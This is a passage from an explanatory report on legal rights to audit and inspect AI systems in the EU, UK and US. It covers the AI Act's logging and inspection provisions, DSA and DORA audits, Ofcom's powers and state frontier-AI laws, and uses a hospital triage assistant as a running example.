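| Audit clause in a contract | The client, or an auditor it appoints | The client can sue, leave, or withhold payment if the contract allows it |
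| Law requiring an audit | The auditor whom the company has to hire | The auditor reports the refusal, and a regulator may fine the company |
| Power of inspection | A regulator's officials, and sometimes experts they appoint | Fines, daily penalties and, under some laws, entry by force |

A contractual right is slow to enforce. A hospital that sued for the log might wait a year for a judgment, and cancelling the contract would leave its emergency department without the assistant. It is better to agree in advance on a consequence for failing to provide the log, such as letting the hospital withhold a tenth of the monthly fee until the auditor has the data. The clause should also name the records it covers, set how long the vendor must keep them, and let the hospital choose the auditor.

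Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives European hospitals a partial right of this kind. A company that processes personal data for a client must allow audits and inspections by the client or an auditor the client appoints. The right exists to check how the company handles personal data, so a vendor could accept an inspection of who had opened patients' records but refuse one of how often the assistant was wrong.

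### Keeping logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts many of its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including the emergency patient triage systems listed in Annex III. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people remotely, the article also sets minimum contents, such as the times of each use and who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for triage, so a vendor might argue that its log complies even though it omits the filter's version.

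Under the Act, both the provider (the company that puts a system on the market) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. *Article 19*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's.

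The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an annual audit. If an auditor starts in January, a vendor that keeps logs only for the minimum period may already have deleted everything from before July. The auditor could argue that a triage system needs a longer period, but a contract that requires 18 months would make that argument unnecessary.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the vendor rents its model, the model's supplier, which isn't the provider of the triage system, may control the record of which version answered a request. In that case, neither the vendor nor the hospital has a duty under these articles to keep that record.

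Article 21 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires providers to give a competent authority access to the logs under the providers' control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Clients and their auditors have no such right.

None of these logging duties applies yet. In July 2026 EU lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them but left the main powers of inspection and evaluation in place:

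| Part of the AI Act | Subject | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 | Recording, keeping and disclosing logs | 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside certification |
| Article 74 | National authorities' access to documents, data and source code | August 2026 |
| Article 75a | Inspections by the EU's AI Office | August 2026 |
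| Article 92 | Evaluation of general-purpose models | August 2026 |

The triage assistant is on the Annex III list, so the duties should apply to it from December 2027. If it also counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, the vendor might argue for the later date. An assistant already on sale before the relevant date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. But a system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor with an older product therefore has a reason to describe its updates as minor.

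### What European authorities can inspect

National market surveillance authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, a provider must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and audits based on the provider's documents and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Authorities will find it hard to meet the first condition until December 2027, because the requirements don't apply before then.

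The EU's general rules on product enforcement also let the authorities inspect without notice, enter business premises, and obtain product samples under a cover identity. Article 74 lets them conduct the unannounced inspections and covert sampling remotely. A regulator could therefore open an account under another name and test a hosted system without the operator recognising the queries, which an auditor hired by the operator usually can't do.

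The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises a system instead of the national authority if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. There are exceptions for areas such as policing and regulated products. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The July regulation lets the Office's officials enter business premises, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms and records. They can also order a company to preserve data and bring in outside auditors. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the Office must get it first.

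A company that resists risks a fine and a penalty for each day of delay. The daily penalty can reach 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, that is up to €500,000 a day. The company can ignore a simple request for information without penalty, but it can be fined if it gives the AI Office a misleading answer. To compel an answer, the AI Office has to adopt a formal decision.

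Because the triage vendor rents its model, a national authority would supervise the assistant, but the Commission could examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows evaluations of general-purpose models to check whether the provider complies with the Act when the documents it has supplied are insufficient, or to investigate risks large enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations and can fine a provider that refuses access. The Commission's notice on its enforcement powers gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for those powers over the most advanced models.

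The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) followed in July with detailed rules. Access can extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the provider's own employees can reach. That is more than either Anthropic or OpenAI granted its embedded evaluators in 2026. But the rules don't mention entering premises or interviewing staff, so an expert with full access to a model might still not get to speak to the engineers who know about its faults.

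The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, so that the provider can't learn the test questions and prepare for them next time. This leaves a deliberate gap in the log, which a later auditor might mistake for missing records unless the Commission confirms the dates.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment. Evaluators therefore don't need the provider to invite them back, though they may still want further work from the Commission.

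### Audits of the largest online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer its questions. The auditor can't have done related consulting work for the company in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result.

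This is a statutory right of access, but the auditor cannot force entry. It can report the platform's refusal, and the Commission can then investigate and fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can also inspect a platform's premises and demand explanations of its algorithms under Article 69, and order access to databases and appoint outside experts under Article 72.

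The first audit reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. Many platforms received a negative overall opinion, even though they had chosen and paid their auditors. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, failing a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform with one missing field in its public ad archive could get the same label as one that had ignored risks to children. Readers had to read the separate conclusions on each obligation to tell such cases apart.

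The reports contained recommendations, and each platform had a month to explain how it would carry them out or why it would not. The audits are annual, so the next auditor can check whether the platform carried out the recommendations.

Researchers and civil-society groups criticised the audits for lacking depth. Auditors often measured a platform against benchmarks that the platform had supplied, and often checked that it had a process for assessing risks without testing whether the assessment was right. Different firms used different methods, which made platforms hard to compare. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating, although readers most wanted conclusions on those. An auditor of the triage assistant would likewise be checking only the process if they confirmed that the vendor holds a monthly meeting about errors but did not regrade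 any suggestions.

These weaknesses now matter for AI too, because the July regulation makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the first step in assessing an AI system built into one of these platforms. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but it may start from an audit that used the company's own benchmarks.

### Banks' rights over their computing suppliers

European banks have the strongest client rights of any described here. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers computing services that banks, insurers and other financial firms buy from outside suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. They can take copies of relevant documents on the supplier's premises.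 If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the bank and the supplier can agree on another way to provide the same assurance.

A bank that uses a hosted AI model to block fraudulent payments could probably rely on these terms, but a hospital using the same company's model for triage would have to negotiate them, with far less bargaining power than a law would give it.

Regulators can also inspect the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Under Article 39, the authority responsible for each supplier can inspect its head office, operations centres and other premises. A supplier that refuses risks daily penalties, but it may worry more about losing customers, because national regulators can require banks to end their contracts with it.

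### Ofcom's powers in the UK

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 against search engines and services where users share content. It can enter a company's business premises without a warrant after at least seven days' notice, or apply to a court for a warrant when it has reason to suspect a breach. It can also issue an audit notice, which can require a company to let officials in, show them documents, let them watch the service operating and make staff available for interview. The company pays for the audit.

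Ofcom can require a company to let it view a live test of an algorithm remotely, or to pay for a specialist's report and help the specialist prepare it. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and intentionally obstructing an inspection is a crime.

These powers would suit an investigation of why a platform's AI recommended harmful videos to children, but they would not help the hospital, because a triage assistant used only by nurses is neither a search engine nor a service for sharing content.

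### Audits and reports in the United States

The new American laws on frontier AI mainly require companies to publish and report. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts these laws, under which developers assess and disclose their own risks, with Illinois's law, which adds outside verification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

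| Text | Access to premises | Access to logs | What the company has to produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | Safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | None | Safety framework and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No express right | Not named, but the auditor gets materials it reasonably needs | The same kinds of report, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |
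| White House Accord | Not settled by the announced deadlines | Not settled by the announced deadlines | An outside auditor by 31 December 2026, voluntarily |

State attorneys general can still demand documents when they investigate a suspected breach of the law. Unlike a routine right to inspect, this power requires an official to have some reason for suspicion first.

Illinois's law, signed on 6 July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million need an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on safety frameworks. The audit covers matters such as how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and who is responsible for controlling them, so it wouldn't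 establish how many patients a hospital product underrates.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Logs could easily count as necessary if the developer claims to monitor its models' behaviour, but the two sides may disagree about this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the first chamber passed it, lets a developer require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and limit note-taking and copying. The auditor would have no right to inspect the premises and might have to reconstruct its evidence from memory.

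The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish it and send the same copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can redact that copy for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Under the text that the first chamber of the Illinois General Assembly passed, those two offices can request the report, but only in redacted form. The officials who enforce the law may therefore know no more than the public about why an auditor reached an unfavourable conclusion. The same text requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

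The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's list of punishable failures includes missing reports, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework, but doesn't separately mention obstructing the auditor. An auditor denied important evidence can still say so in its report, which by law must describe the information the auditor reviewed.

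At the federal level, six companies signed up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will be choosing auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors have to check. A company that later refused its auditor a log would break a public promise to the president, but not a law.

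### Foreign hosts, further suppliers and shared certificates

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses a triage vendor in Dublin. The vendor rents its model from a company in California, which runs it on a cloud company's servers in Virginia. European law is much easier to apply to some parts of this chain than to others.

Inspectors generally have no power to enter premises in another country. The July regulation limits the AI Office to premises in the EU, and a British warrant has no force in Virginia. Officials who entered an office in Dublin could still make staff retrieve records stored in America, since their powers cover data on any medium. But they couldn't pick a server in Virginia at random and check for themselves which model it had loaded. They would have to watch on a screen as an engineer checked, or rely on attestation by trusted hardware.

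Under Article 92, the Commission can demand access to a model wherever its servers are, because the duty falls on the provider or its representative. The Commission's main leverage is the European market. DORA goes further by allowing inspections outside the EU, but only if the supplier consents and the foreign country's authorities don't object. DORA also lets banks keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a European subsidiary within a year, which gives regulators somewhere to deliver their demands.

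A contract binds only the parties to it, so the hospital's audit clause gives it rights against the vendor in Dublin but none against the other suppliers in the chain, the model company and the cloud company.

The revised Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. But the duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest, and the access goes to the provider, not to the hospital's auditor.

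The hospital can use a flow-down clause to require the vendor to obtain matching audit rights from its own suppliers. EU rules require banks to do this for important subcontracted services. A small triage vendor may be unable to get such terms from a large AI company, and the hospital should at least know this before it signs. It could ask the vendor to save the model version returned with each reply, although this records only what the supplier reported.

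Operators often offer clients a certificate or a shared audit report instead of an inspection, for a good practical reason. If a vendor's 40 hospital clients each sent an auditor for a week, the vendor would have visitors for most of the year, and each visitor might see other hospitals' data. A single inspection on behalf of all 40 would cost less and could be more thorough.

A certificate is a poor substitute for an inspection if it doesn't cover what the hospital needs to check. A SOC 2 report, common among cloud companies, covers controls over areas such as security and availability, and may leave out the model's supplier. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and doesn't certify a product's error rate. Before accepting either, the hospital should check its scope and dates, what the auditor tested and which tests failed.

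The EU's detailed rules under DORA are a sensible compromise. Banks can use certificates and share the cost of a joint audit, but for critical services they can't rely on certificates alone indefinitely and must keep the right to inspect for themselves. That right matters in cases like the triage vendor's. An auditor could correctly certify that only authorised engineers changed the vendor's routing rules, but this check wouldn't catch the rule that sent long patient notes to the overflow server, because an authorised engineer wrote it.
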